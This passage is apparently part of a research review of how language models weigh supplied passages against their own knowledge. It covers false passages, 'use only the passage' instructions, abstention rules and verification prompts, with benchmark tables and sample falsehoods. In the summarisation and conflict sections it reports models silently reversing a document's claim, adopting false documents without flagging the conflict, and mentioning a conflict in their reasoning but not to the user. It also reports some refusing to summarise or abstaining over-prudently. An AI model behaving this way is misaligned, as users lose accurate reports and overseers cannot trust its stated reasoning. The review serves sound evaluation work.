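The results fit the last prediction best. Changing the instruction moved the share of false answers by 29 to 94 percentage points, more than anything else in the study.

The evidence for the prediction about knowledge is good but varies by model. The study estimated how well a model knew a fact by how many people had viewed the Wikipedia page about its subject. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the passage's false answer for 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of famous ones. The difference was almost as large for GPT-5.5 and very small for Gemini. GPT-5.5 also kept its own answer much more often when that answer appeared in the conversation as its earlier turn. Quoting the answer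 in the prompt after "You said" had little effect. Someone who asks a question first and pastes in the document afterwards may therefore get a different answer from someone who does both at once.

The study didn't test its prediction about convincing passages. All its false sentences had the same assertive form, and the support for the prediction comes from comparing other researchers' experiments. Even when it hadn't answered first, Llama accepted only 72% of false sentences about famous subjects, compared with 95% for obscure ones, which doesn't fit the prediction well. The study attributes part of this gap to absurd substitutes, such as a sentence that made an Assyrian king the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

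The last column of the table also has a problem, because the study kept questions that the models couldn't answer. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the 450 questions correctly and DeepSeek only 40%. Some of DeepSeek's 71% is therefore probably due to not knowing the answer rather than not following the instruction. Its rate was also higher for obscure subjects (77%) than for famous ones (39%), which fits this explanation.

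### The same conflict in different tasks

A false passage does more harm in some tasks than in others. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, measured this by keeping the conflict the same and changing the task. They first identified each model's beliefs by asking it about rival answers in several wordings. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. In their example, a model believes that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible contradiction attributes the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and the implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

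The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model. The first row shows how closely the model's copied text matched the right sentence, and the other two rows show accuracy.

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4% | 79.5% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
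| Answer from the passage only | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |
| Answer from background knowledge only | 76.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 48.4% |

Accuracy hardly fell on the copying task, since a model can copy a sentence without considering whether it is true. In the other two tasks, a plausible falsehood is easier to accept but harder to ignore, so adding an explanation of why the passage was right raised accuracy by about 15 points when the instruction said to use the passage and lowered it by about 22 points when the instruction said not to.

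GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty. Told to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. Told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. GPT-5.5's column above is perfect, but the two tests differed in more than the model. Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that included the model's own answer as an option, and they had a program make the implausible passages hard to believe on purpose.

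The plausible contradictions come from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. When the instruction is to use background knowledge, an answer counts as accurate only if it matches the one the model would have given without the passage. A model that switches to the passage's answer is therefore scored as wrong for breaking the instruction, even though its new answer may be true.

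Repeating the passage can also make a model rely on it. Sun and colleagues repeated the passage until it was as long as the version with an explanation. When the passage was the right source, this helped about as much as the explanation did, or more. They write in their summary that repetition hurts tasks that need background knowledge, but in their detailed discussion they write that the models were not "overly distracted" in those tasks. The evidence of harm is therefore much weaker for repetition than for explanations.

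They also tried more forceful instructions on two small models, which did not reliably help. The mildest version began "Try to answer based on", the middle one included "based only on", and the strongest included "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Going from the middle version to the strongest raised Mistral-7B's average score from 46.5% to 49.5% but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5% to 30.8%.

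### True passages about something else

So far the false answer has come from a false passage. A true passage can produce one too if it concerns a different person, place or time. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions to compare the two. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25. The researchers wrote three short passages for it:

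- The applicable passage gives $4.25 for January 1, 1997.
- The false passage gives $5.15 for the same date.
- The out-of-scope passage gives $5.15 for January 1, 1998, which is true.

The experiments covered six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mainly using questions that each model could answer without a passage. With no instruction about how to use the passages, false passages led the models to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time and out-of-scope passages 29.3% of the time. OLMo-2-13B raised the out-of-scope average, because those passages led it to the wrong answer 72.8% of the time, compared with an average of 20.6% for the other five models.

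Adding the applicable passage cut the error rate to 0.9% when the other passage was out of scope, but only to 21.0% when the other passage was false. The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when it came second.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to use only evidence that applies to "the exact entity, time, population, and conditions asked about". They also told the models not to use outside knowledge to correct the evidence, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the evidence didn't settle the question. The table shows how often the models gave the response these instructions call for.

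| Passages supplied | Response the instruction calls for | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | Abstain | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False | The false answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Applicable | The right answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Applicable and out-of-scope | The right answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Applicable and false | Abstain | 1.7% | 44.5% |

In the first row, the instruction worked fairly well. It halved the errors from out-of-scope passages, to 15.1%. It also reduced right answers from 56.8% to 7.0%, but the models could only have got those from memory, which the instruction had ruled out, so the drop is a sign that they followed it. Someone who just wanted to know the minimum wage would still be worse off, because the models could have given it from memory.

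In the third row, accuracy fell by 7 points even though the passage states the right answer and the instruction allows it. Abstention accounts for very little of this, since the models mostly chose other wrong options. Most of the drop came from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models differed even more in the last row, where Gemma-3-12B abstained in 99.4% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 7.2%.

Part of the problem is that the models didn't always detect the mismatch. When asked separately whether an out-of-scope passage applied to the question, they correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time, even though the passage stated its date or place. Even when they judged this correctly, they chose the wrong answer to the question itself in 20.3% of cases. These models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, so larger models that reason before answering may well do better.

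The instruction also combined a request to check what the evidence applied to, a ban on background knowledge and a rule for abstaining. A writer worried only about wrong dates could ask for the check and still let the model use what it knows. Wang and colleagues didn't test that version, but it would allow the models to give correct answers from memory.

### When the false answer is the right one

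Whether a model should repeat a false claim from a passage depends on what the question is about. If a novel makes Sydney the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the right answer to a question about the novel but the wrong one for someone filling in a visa form. Both prompts can contain the same passage and the same instruction to "use only the passage".

Some passages contradict what a model knows only because its knowledge is out of date. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a passage names Elon Musk as the chief executive of Twitter, but GPT-3.5 answers "Jack Dorsey" because its training ended before the change. Following the passage would have given the correct answer until Musk gave up the post in 2023. A date on the passage would help a model distinguish an update from a mistake.

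Summaries are a clearer case, because a summary should report what a document claims whether or not the claim is true. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' summaries do this, using 940 pairs of documents written like reports on large studies. The documents in each pair were identical except that one reached a conclusion the models agreed with and the other reached the opposite one. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate note of disagreement.

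Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed every false sentence about film directors when told to, but it faithfully summarized only 66.7% of the documents that conflicted with its beliefs, compared with 99% of those that matched them. All the other models had a gap too, the smallest being about 4 points. The gap was largest on health misinformation and social bias, and it almost disappeared on political and moral questions, where the models held no firm belief.

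Some failures were worse than others. On the safety-related documents, Claude mostly refused to write the summary, which a user will notice. A version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of cases, so a reader would have believed the document said the opposite of what it did. Real documents may be less of a problem. When the researchers used health misinformation from social media, such reversals nearly disappeared, and the models mostly weakened the claims instead.

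An explicit instruction to be faithful raised faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points but made five of the fifteen models less faithful. Gemma-3-12B shows how this can happen. Without the instruction, it often reported a harmful claim accurately and added a separate warning, which was the only way to both follow the passage and be honest. The instruction ruled out the warning by forbidding the model to add any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", and its faithfulness on documents with such claims fell by 26.3 points.

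Zahraei and colleagues limit their complaint to requests to report what a source claims. They contrast these with questions like "should I drink bleach?", where the user may act on the answer and the model ought to step in. For such questions the danger is the opposite, that the model accepts a false document without mentioning any conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) calls this "silent adoption" and found it was the main failure in five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. Gemini and the two open models pointed out the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. All five were also much more likely to mention a conflict when they kept their own answer than when they took the document's.

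For most work with documents, asking the model to report the passage's claim and any correction separately is probably better than telling it to "use only the passage." The instruction could be "Say what the passage claims and attribute it to the passage. If you think the claim is wrong, say so in a separate sentence." For the leaflet, the model would then answer, "The leaflet says the capital is Sydney. The capital is in fact Canberra."

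## What happens when the passage does not contain the answer

Suppose a leaflet lists the opening hours of museums in Sydney but doesn't mention Australia's capital. Someone asks a model what the capital is and tells it to use only the leaflet. The model can decline to answer, or it can break the instruction and answer "Canberra".

If a model is instructed to answer only from the passage and the passage does not contain the answer, abstaining is correct. But if answers are scored against the facts, a model that always follows the instruction scores zero on these questions, the same as a model that has no relevant background knowledge.

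### When there are no facts to use

Arquimedes Canedo measured the size of this effect in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*. The study put 125 questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models normally received 50 facts from a knowledge graph instead of a passage. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as two items and the relation between them, such as (Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea). Canedo replaced these facts with the line "No facts are available" in one test, and with the facts for a different question in another.

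The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and here measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. A dash means the paper gives no score for that combination.

| Instruction | No facts | Another question's facts | The right facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "using only the provided facts" | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.579 |
| The same restriction, reworded | 0.019 | – | 0.560 |
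| Use the facts "along with your own knowledge" | – | 0.231 | 0.627 |
| Answer "to the best of your knowledge" | 0.299 | – | – |

A model that obeyed either of the first two instructions perfectly would score 0 when given no facts. The scores of 0.035 and 0.019 therefore suggest that the models obeyed almost completely, even though the main restrictive prompt has no rule about abstaining.

The paper is inconsistent about which prompt produced the 0.299. The introduction attributes it to the prompt that allows facts and knowledge together, but a later section attributes it to the plain "best of your knowledge" prompt, and a table marks the test with the first prompt as "not run". The fall from 0.299 to 0.035 therefore reflects every difference between the plain prompt and the restrictive one, including a required answer format. The restriction still very probably caused most of the fall, since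 changing how the scoring program read the answers made no difference here.

The facts in the middle column are true but don't help answer the question, so those scores show what models do when the passage lacks the answer. Canedo interprets the score of 0.005 as models declining to answer. When the prompt allowed background knowledge, the score was 0.231, and almost all of it came from memory. Models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on those they couldn't.

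Permission to use background knowledge did not help every model equally. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with the useless facts and 0.334 with no facts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the useless facts. Irrelevant facts apparently keep some models from using what they know, even when the prompt allows it.

### How the restriction made good facts look harmful

An early version of the study reported that facts help with simple questions but hurt with complicated ones, a finding Canedo has since retracted. The table, which groups questions by how many relations the database query needs, shows why. The scores in the second column follow from differences the paper reports.

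| Relations | No facts, own knowledge allowed | Right facts, restricted | No facts, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The original comparison, between the second and third columns, changed two things at once. The models with facts were also under the restriction, while the models without facts could use their memory. Scores were lower with facts, by 0.08 for three relations and 0.34 for four, which looked like evidence that models reason badly over facts written as text. When both groups are under the restriction, as in the last two columns, facts raise the score in every row. The rise for four relations, 0.15, is based on only 12 questions and could be chance.

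This mistake is easy to make because an instruction to use only the given facts looks pointless once a researcher has removed those facts, so the researcher removes the instruction too.

The "right" facts also often lacked the answer. When the question was where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the software matched the name to the wrong people and supplied facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. A model limited to those facts has to abstain and scores zero, while a model allowed to use its memory can answer "Twickenham". Only 4 of the 11 four-relation questions checked for this had all their answers among the facts. The harder questions also came from a different collection than the easier ones, so these results can't show whether the number of relations itself matters.

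Despite the retraction, supplying facts may still sometimes hurt performance. When models could use both facts and their own knowledge, they scored 0.425 on the four-relation questions, compared with 0.545 without facts. That comparison is weak evidence because it again uses two different prompts and the same 12 questions.

### The cost when the passage does have the answer

Most people who write "use only the passage" expect the passage to contain the answer, and want to know how much the restriction hurts performance when it does. Canedo concludes that the experiment can't measure this, although the first table seems to suggest a loss of about 0.05, the difference between 0.579 and 0.627.

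The answer format complicates the comparison. The restrictive prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", followed by the evidence. The other prompt set no format, so models usually replied in ordinary prose. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and, if it found none, used a fallback method to read the free text. The restriction lowered the score by 0.045 with the fallback on and raised it by 0.039 with the fallback off. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same responses. The fallback found 76 answers that the program would otherwise have missed, all of them from the prompt without a format.

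A fair test would require the same format under both prompts and check that the program reads both sets of answers equally well. In the multiple-choice test by Wang and colleagues, which avoids the format problem, accuracy with the right passage fell by about 7 points. But their instruction combined several rules, so the restriction may not have caused the drop.

### Puzzles with a missing example

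The line "No facts are available" makes it obvious that the answer is missing. Majmudar and Filatova tested a subtler gap in *Load-Bearing Context*, the study of linguistics olympiad puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations and asks for new translations. The researchers prompted models to solve each question "strictly and entirely" from this material, or to output "N/A".

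To find out which examples a puzzle can't do without, the researchers defined a Question Damage Score for each one:

> D(j) = number of questions that need a word found only in example j

A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or in its correct answer. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, the third example is *samano tathāgato hoti*, "The philosopher is enlightened", and it is the only example that contains *hoti*, "is". One question asks for the English translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and another asks for the Pali translation of "The meaning of the world is god". Deleting the third example removes the only evidence for *hoti*, which both questions need.

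Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example with a score above zero. The researchers made two altered versions of every puzzle, one with its highest-scoring example removed and one with a randomly chosen example removed. They also ran the puzzles with no examples.

| Model | Abstained, of 106 altered puzzles | Of these, had answered the intact puzzle | Right answers with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
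| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 | 15.1% |

Claude abstained most, but its abstentions didn't depend on what was missing. Of its 21 new abstentions, 10 followed a random deletion and 11 a targeted one. The counts are per puzzle, so they may miss cases where a model wrote "N/A" for one question and answered the rest.

The last column is the best evidence that the restriction doesn't fully work. With every example removed, the models still attempted most puzzles, and their correct answers can't have come from the examples.

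Right answers after a single deletion are harder to interpret. Gemini scored 0.88 on the Pali puzzle both with and without the third example. The puzzle has eight questions, so Gemini got seven right each time, including at least one of the two that need *hoti*. It may have remembered the puzzle, which dates from 2013, or it may know some Pali. But a solver who had never seen the puzzle and knew no Pali could notice that *hoti* ends like the verb *nisīdati*, "sits down", and guess that it means "is". That guess would be enough to translate the Pali sentence into English, but producing *hoti* for the English sentence would take knowledge from outside the puzzle.

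The score can also overstate the damage. Under the formula, "The philosopher sits down" requires *samano*, which also appears only in the third example. But a solver could build *samano* from *samane* ("philosophers") and the endings of other nouns. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this limit and call their word count a first approximation.

The researchers also asked Gemini whether the altered puzzles could still be solved. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini judged an altered version unsolvable, then scored at least as well on it as on the original. On seven of these it scored higher, including a Cherokee puzzle where its score rose from 70% to 90%. The researchers find such improvements hard to explain if the model was reasoning from the examples. However, each model attempted each version only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance. On another puzzle, Gemini's score fell from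 100% to 60% after the removal of an example it considered unnecessary. The equal scores are also weak evidence, since in one case Gemini scored zero on both versions.

### Adding a rule for abstaining

Most prompts that restrict a model to a passage also tell it what to do when the passage lacks the answer. How well this works depends partly on the model. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three models on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, each paired with an empty passage. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo abstained 62% of the time. Without the instruction, none of them abstained.

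That last result is less striking than it sounds. A reply counted as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", which a model is unlikely to write unless asked to. "I don't know" would have counted as an answer, so some of GPT-3.5-turbo's failures may have been refusals in other words. Hintsanen also counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so the test measures whether models follow instructions, not whether their answers are accurate. All three models are now old, and the study used only one wording of the instruction.

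Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, separated the effect of the abstention rule from the effect of the source restriction. The study tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and paired each question with several sets of five passages. All the prompts told the models to answer "using ONLY the provided context". The second prompt added that they should abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. The third asked them to reason first about whether the context was sufficient. The table shows the share of questions that the models answered, averaged over the models and two sets of questions.

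| Passages | Restriction only | With abstention rule | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the topic, but without the answer | 6.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| One with a planted false answer, the rest without an answer | 58.2% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| With the right answer | 91.7% | 79.3% | 78.5% |

When the passage did not contain the answer, the restriction alone was nearly enough to make the models abstain. The main exception was Phi-4-mini on one set of questions, which it answered 26.7% of the time without the abstention rule and 1.0% with it. However, even the prompt without that rule suggested that abstaining was an option, because the models had to reply using a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain".

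Even when the passages contained the answer, the rule turned 378 answers into abstentions, and about 46% of those answers had been right.

Setiawan counts any answer in the middle row as a failure. In one example, the question is who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and the passage has been changed to name Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. But a model that answers "Anne Archer" has followed the prompt, because it used only the context and the context contained an answer. With the abstention rule, 63% of the answers in this row repeated the planted name. The wording only requires a model to check whether the context is sufficient, and Setiawan concludes that such prompts make a model do this without checking whether the context is correct.

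When given misleading passages, the models abstained much more often on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two passages, than on Natural Questions, whose questions mostly need one. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name disrupts the chain of facts and makes the falsehood easier to notice. However, the misleading sets contained only one of the two passages that a HotpotQA question needs, in altered form, so a simpler possible explanation is that the models reasonably abstained because the evidence was incomplete.

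### How wording changes the rate

Many organizations use chatbots that answer from a fixed collection of documents, and people will ask them things the documents don't cover. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) simulated this in *Know Or Not* with 331 questions and answers about Singapore government policies. They removed each question's entry from the collection before asking GPT-4o that question, so the model saw related entries but not the one it needed.

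| Prompt | Abstained, given the five closest entries | Abstained, given all remaining entries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: cite a fact, or say "no citation" if none is relevant | 40.2% | 26.6% |
| Strict: rely "strictly on the given context", or say "I don't know" | 60.7% | 49.2% |
| Opinion: answer as a person whose opinions the entries state | 38.4% | 32.0% |

The strict wording raised abstention by about 20 percentage points, but GPT-4o still answered 39% to 51% of the questions. Some of those answers may have been legitimate, because the strict prompt also let the model combine related facts.

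The opinion prompt is based on the technique of attributing a passage to Bob, which had helped GPT-3.5 follow false passages. It made little difference here. Knowing that an answer should be Bob's opinion doesn't help much when Bob hasn't mentioned the subject. (The paper's text reports 47.1% abstention for this prompt with no entries at all, but its table has no result for that combination.)

GPT-4o abstained every time in Hintsanen's test, where the passage was empty. Related entries may make a model more likely to answer, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Setiawan's much smaller models almost always abstained when given related passages that lacked the answer. Those models had to fill in a form, which may have helped by making abstention an explicit choice. The policy questions may also have been easier to answer plausibly from neighboring entries.

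Foo and colleagues also checked the answers GPT-4o gave when it should have abstained. With the five closest entries, about 30% were at least mostly right under the basic prompt and 33% under the strict one. Combining these shares with the abstention rates gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 questions:

| Prompt | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18 | 42 | 40 |
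| Strict | 13 | 26 | 61 |

The strict prompt prevented about 16 wrong answers but also lost about 5 right ones. That is a good tradeoff for a government office, where a wrong answer about a visa or pension can do harm, but a worse one for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer matters less.

Worked examples can also change how often a model abstains. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a prompt with negative examples made a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, abstain more often both when it should and when it shouldn't, which the researchers call "over-prudent".

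Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested what happens when an answer has already come up and the evidence is neutral. When the assistant had stated the answer confidently, abstention fell by 31.9 percentage points in Gemma and 6.7 in gpt-oss. When the user insisted on the answer, abstention rose by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 in Qwen3.5, but hardly changed in Gemma. The insistent user asked the model to confirm a claim, so the rise may come from models saying they couldn't confirm it, which counted as abstaining, rather than from a reaction to pressure.

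### Checks and training

Developers can also enforce abstention outside the prompt. Hintsanen tested a program that blocks an answer when its support looks weak:

> support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A measures how closely three attempts at the question agree, P measures how stable the answer is when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the passage. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the program blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55. When the passage is empty, C is 0, so an answer passes only if A and P total at least 1.35. The program blocked 98% to 100% of answers to the questions with empty passages, including those from GPT-3.5-turbo.

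The method did badly when two sources disagreed. GPT-4o picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, which looked like good support, and the method accepted 70% of those answers. It also requires many calls to the model, about 22 per question when combined with the abstention instruction.

Setiawan tried having models abstain when their answer from the passages differed from their answer from memory. With this check, the share of misleading passage sets they answered fell to 13.3%, but they then answered only 33.4% of questions when the passages were good. Small models' answers from memory are often wrong, so the check rejected many correct answers from the passages.

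Training can make a model prefer to abstain. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. They took 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and made versions without the supporting passage or any other passage on its topic. For these versions, they ranked abstaining above any attempt to answer, even a legally correct one. Training on these and other comparisons improved the reward models' choices by up to 25.6 percentage points. A model trained with such scores should learn to abstain when its documents don't contain the answer, even if it could have answered correctly from memory.

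## Instructions that say which source wins

Many people who give a model a passage want it to rely on the passage but also to use its own knowledge to notice when the passage is wrong. An instruction that allows both sources therefore needs to establish which one takes priority when they disagree. Some prompts state this openly, as in "if the document contradicts what you know, follow the document". Others imply a priority that the writer may not have noticed.

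A request to check the passage can implicitly set a rule about which source wins. Suppose a prompt says, "Check that the leaflet is relevant and consistent. If it is, answer from it." If the leaflet calls Sydney the capital of Australia but is relevant and doesn't contradict itself, it passes, and a model that follows the prompt answers "Sydney". The prompt therefore ranks the leaflet above the model's knowledge, even though it asks for a check. Adding "and accurate" would help only if the prompt also said what to do with an inaccurate leaflet. Otherwise, the model could either answer "Canberra" or decline to answer.

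Without an instruction about which source wins, models tend to favor what they are given over what they already know. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, asked 27 models multiple-choice questions and added a claim about the answer, attributed to the user or to a document. Models that would have been wrong on their own adopted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, but models that would have been right kept their answer against a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. These are older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Even so, a prompt that gives the passage priority often pushes a model further towards a source it already favors.

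### Checking a passage and ranking it

Lai and Huang designed *FutureBench* to find out how much of a checking prompt's effect comes from the check and how much from the ranking. It has 3,629 questions about dated news events, each with a true, a false and an insufficient passage. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered only the later set.)

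The table shows the main prompts that come with a passage.

| Prompt | Source that wins | Check | If the passage is insufficient or unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Background knowledge | None | Answer from knowledge |
| Context only | Passage | None, beyond whether it supports an answer | Abstain |
| Verify | Passage | Whether it is sufficient, relevant, consistent and trustworthy | Abstain |
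| Passage-first | Passage | None | Answer from knowledge if it is insufficient |
| Soft | Background knowledge | Weigh it against knowledge | Answer from knowledge |
| Adversarial-Aware | Background knowledge | None, but a warning that it may be "deliberately misleading" | Answer from knowledge |
| Knowledge-Anchor | Background knowledge | Compare it with an answer the model has already worked out | Keep that answer |

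Verify makes the passage the "primary basis for your decision". It lets the model use its own knowledge to detect obvious contradictions, but not to supply a different answer.

For events before the cutoffs, Verify raised false-answer adoption in every model and also lowered accuracy on true passages.

| Model | False answers adopted, Baseline | False answers adopted, Verify | Accuracy on true passages, Baseline | Accuracy on true passages, Verify |
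|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

One question asks whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage names Julian Castro. With that passage, o4-mini answered "Becerra" under Baseline and "Castro" under Verify. Across the whole set, o4-mini switched to the false passage's answer on 976 questions when the prompt changed from Baseline to Verify, and switched away from it on six.

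Much of this follows from the wording of the prompts. Baseline already favors background knowledge. Under Verify, a model that follows the instruction literally should repeat the planted answer if the passage looks sound and abstain if it doesn't, so it can never correct a false passage. Lai and Huang score answers against the facts, so they mark such a model wrong when it accepts a convincing false passage. The results therefore don't show that asking a model to check a passage makes it worse at checking.

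The check caught few falsehoods, even when the model knew enough to catch them. The next table splits the questions by whether the model had answered correctly without a passage. The Verify figures are the Baseline rates plus the changes Lai and Huang report.

| Model | Known questions, Baseline | Known questions, Verify | Unknown questions, Baseline | Unknown questions, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
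| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 76.4% | 90.3% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 53.8% | 94.9% |

Under Verify, GPT-5.1 accepted about 70% of the false answers to questions it could answer correctly by itself, even though the prompt explicitly allowed it to use its own knowledge to spot contradictions.

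Adoption rose more on known questions than on unknown ones in all five models, but for three of them this is partly because adoption on unknown questions was already above 90% and had little room to rise. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini had more room, and their rates rose on both kinds of question. The increase on known questions does more harm, because the planted answer usually replaces a correct one there, while on unknown questions it often replaces an abstention or another mistake. Of GPT-5.1's 599 new adoptions, 552 replaced answers that were right under Baseline.

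In the Baseline column, DeepSeek-V3 repeated 63.2% of the false answers to questions it knew, although the prompt told it to give the answer it believed. This instruction is a weaker form of knowledge priority than it first appears, because a fluent passage can still change what the model treats as correct.

The drop on true passages is harder to explain as obedience. It came almost entirely from abstentions, which replaced 536 of the 550 right answers that GPT-5.1 lost. Sometimes a model abstained when given a true passage but accepted a false one on the same question. For example, o4-mini was asked which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. It abstained when the passage correctly said the America First Caucus, and accepted a false passage that said the Freedom First Caucus. GPT-5.1 did the same on 186 of the 958 questions it had answered correctly with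 both passages under Baseline.

Some of these abstentions may have been reasonable, since a true passage could pass the automated checks without clearly supporting its answer. Even under Baseline, DeepSeek-V3 missed more than a fifth of the questions with a true passage, which suggests that some passages were less helpful than intended.

### Events the models don't know about

Unaided, the models could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about events after their training cutoffs. A false passage could therefore displace few right answers, and the models had little knowledge to check the passage against.

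Here, Verify raised false-answer adoption only in o4-mini, by 13.7 percentage points. It hardly changed the rate in GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and lowered it in the other three models because they abstained more, not because they answered better. Claude 3.7 stopped giving the planted answer in 247 cases and abstained in 243 of them. Verify made Claude abstain more without making it better at telling true passages from false ones. Its adoption of false answers fell by 10.7 points, but it also used true passages less, and its accuracy on them fell by 15.6 points.

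To separate the ranking from the check, Lai and Huang ran two more prompts on 902 of these questions. The table gives false-answer adoption.

| Model | Soft | Baseline | Verify | Passage-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.0% | 82.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.5% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
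| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 92.2% | 97.0% |

Passage-first gives the passage priority without asking for a check. In all five models, adoption was higher under Passage-first than under Baseline, and lower under Verify than under Passage-first. In o4-mini, Passage-first raised adoption by 15.1 points and switching to Verify lowered it by only 1.8, so Verify stayed above Baseline. In Llama, Passage-first raised adoption by 6.0 points and switching to Verify lowered it by 17.5, so Verify fell below Baseline.

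The second change may not be due to checking, because the prompts also differ in what they tell the model to do when a passage fails. Passage-first tells it to use its own knowledge, while Verify tells it to abstain. Abstentions account for most of the reduction where Lai and Huang traced it, so the abstention rule might have worked almost as well without the check. They acknowledge that the templates differ in wording as well as in priority and checking, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one instruction.

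Two shorter tests on o4-mini fit the idea of a hidden ranking. A prompt called Brief instructs the model to answer from the passage if it judges the passage "reliable and sufficient", and otherwise lets it use its own knowledge. Brief never calls the passage the primary source, yet adoption was 89.5%, compared with 82.3% under Baseline. Adoption was 93.0% under a longer checking prompt that let the model choose which source to trust. A model with no other information about an event can easily judge a false passage reliable when it is written as a news report.

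### Changing only the priority

A second study compares two priorities more directly. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, gave fifteen systems passages in which they had changed one statement to support a wrong answer. Their Strict prompt makes the documents the primary source of truth even when they appear mistaken. Their Soft prompt, which is not the one in *FutureBench*, lets the model's knowledge overrule them. The main score is the misleading rate:

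> misleading rate = questions where the model gives the planted answer / questions it answered correctly without a passage

A response that also contains the right answer doesn't count as misled. The average rate of misled responses across the systems was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points higher under Strict than under Soft, depending on the question set. For GPT-5.6 on one set of trivia questions, the rate was 8% to 9% under Soft and 20% to 21% under Strict. Accuracy with unaltered passages was almost the same under both prompts on average, so Strict didn't simply make the models worse at answering.

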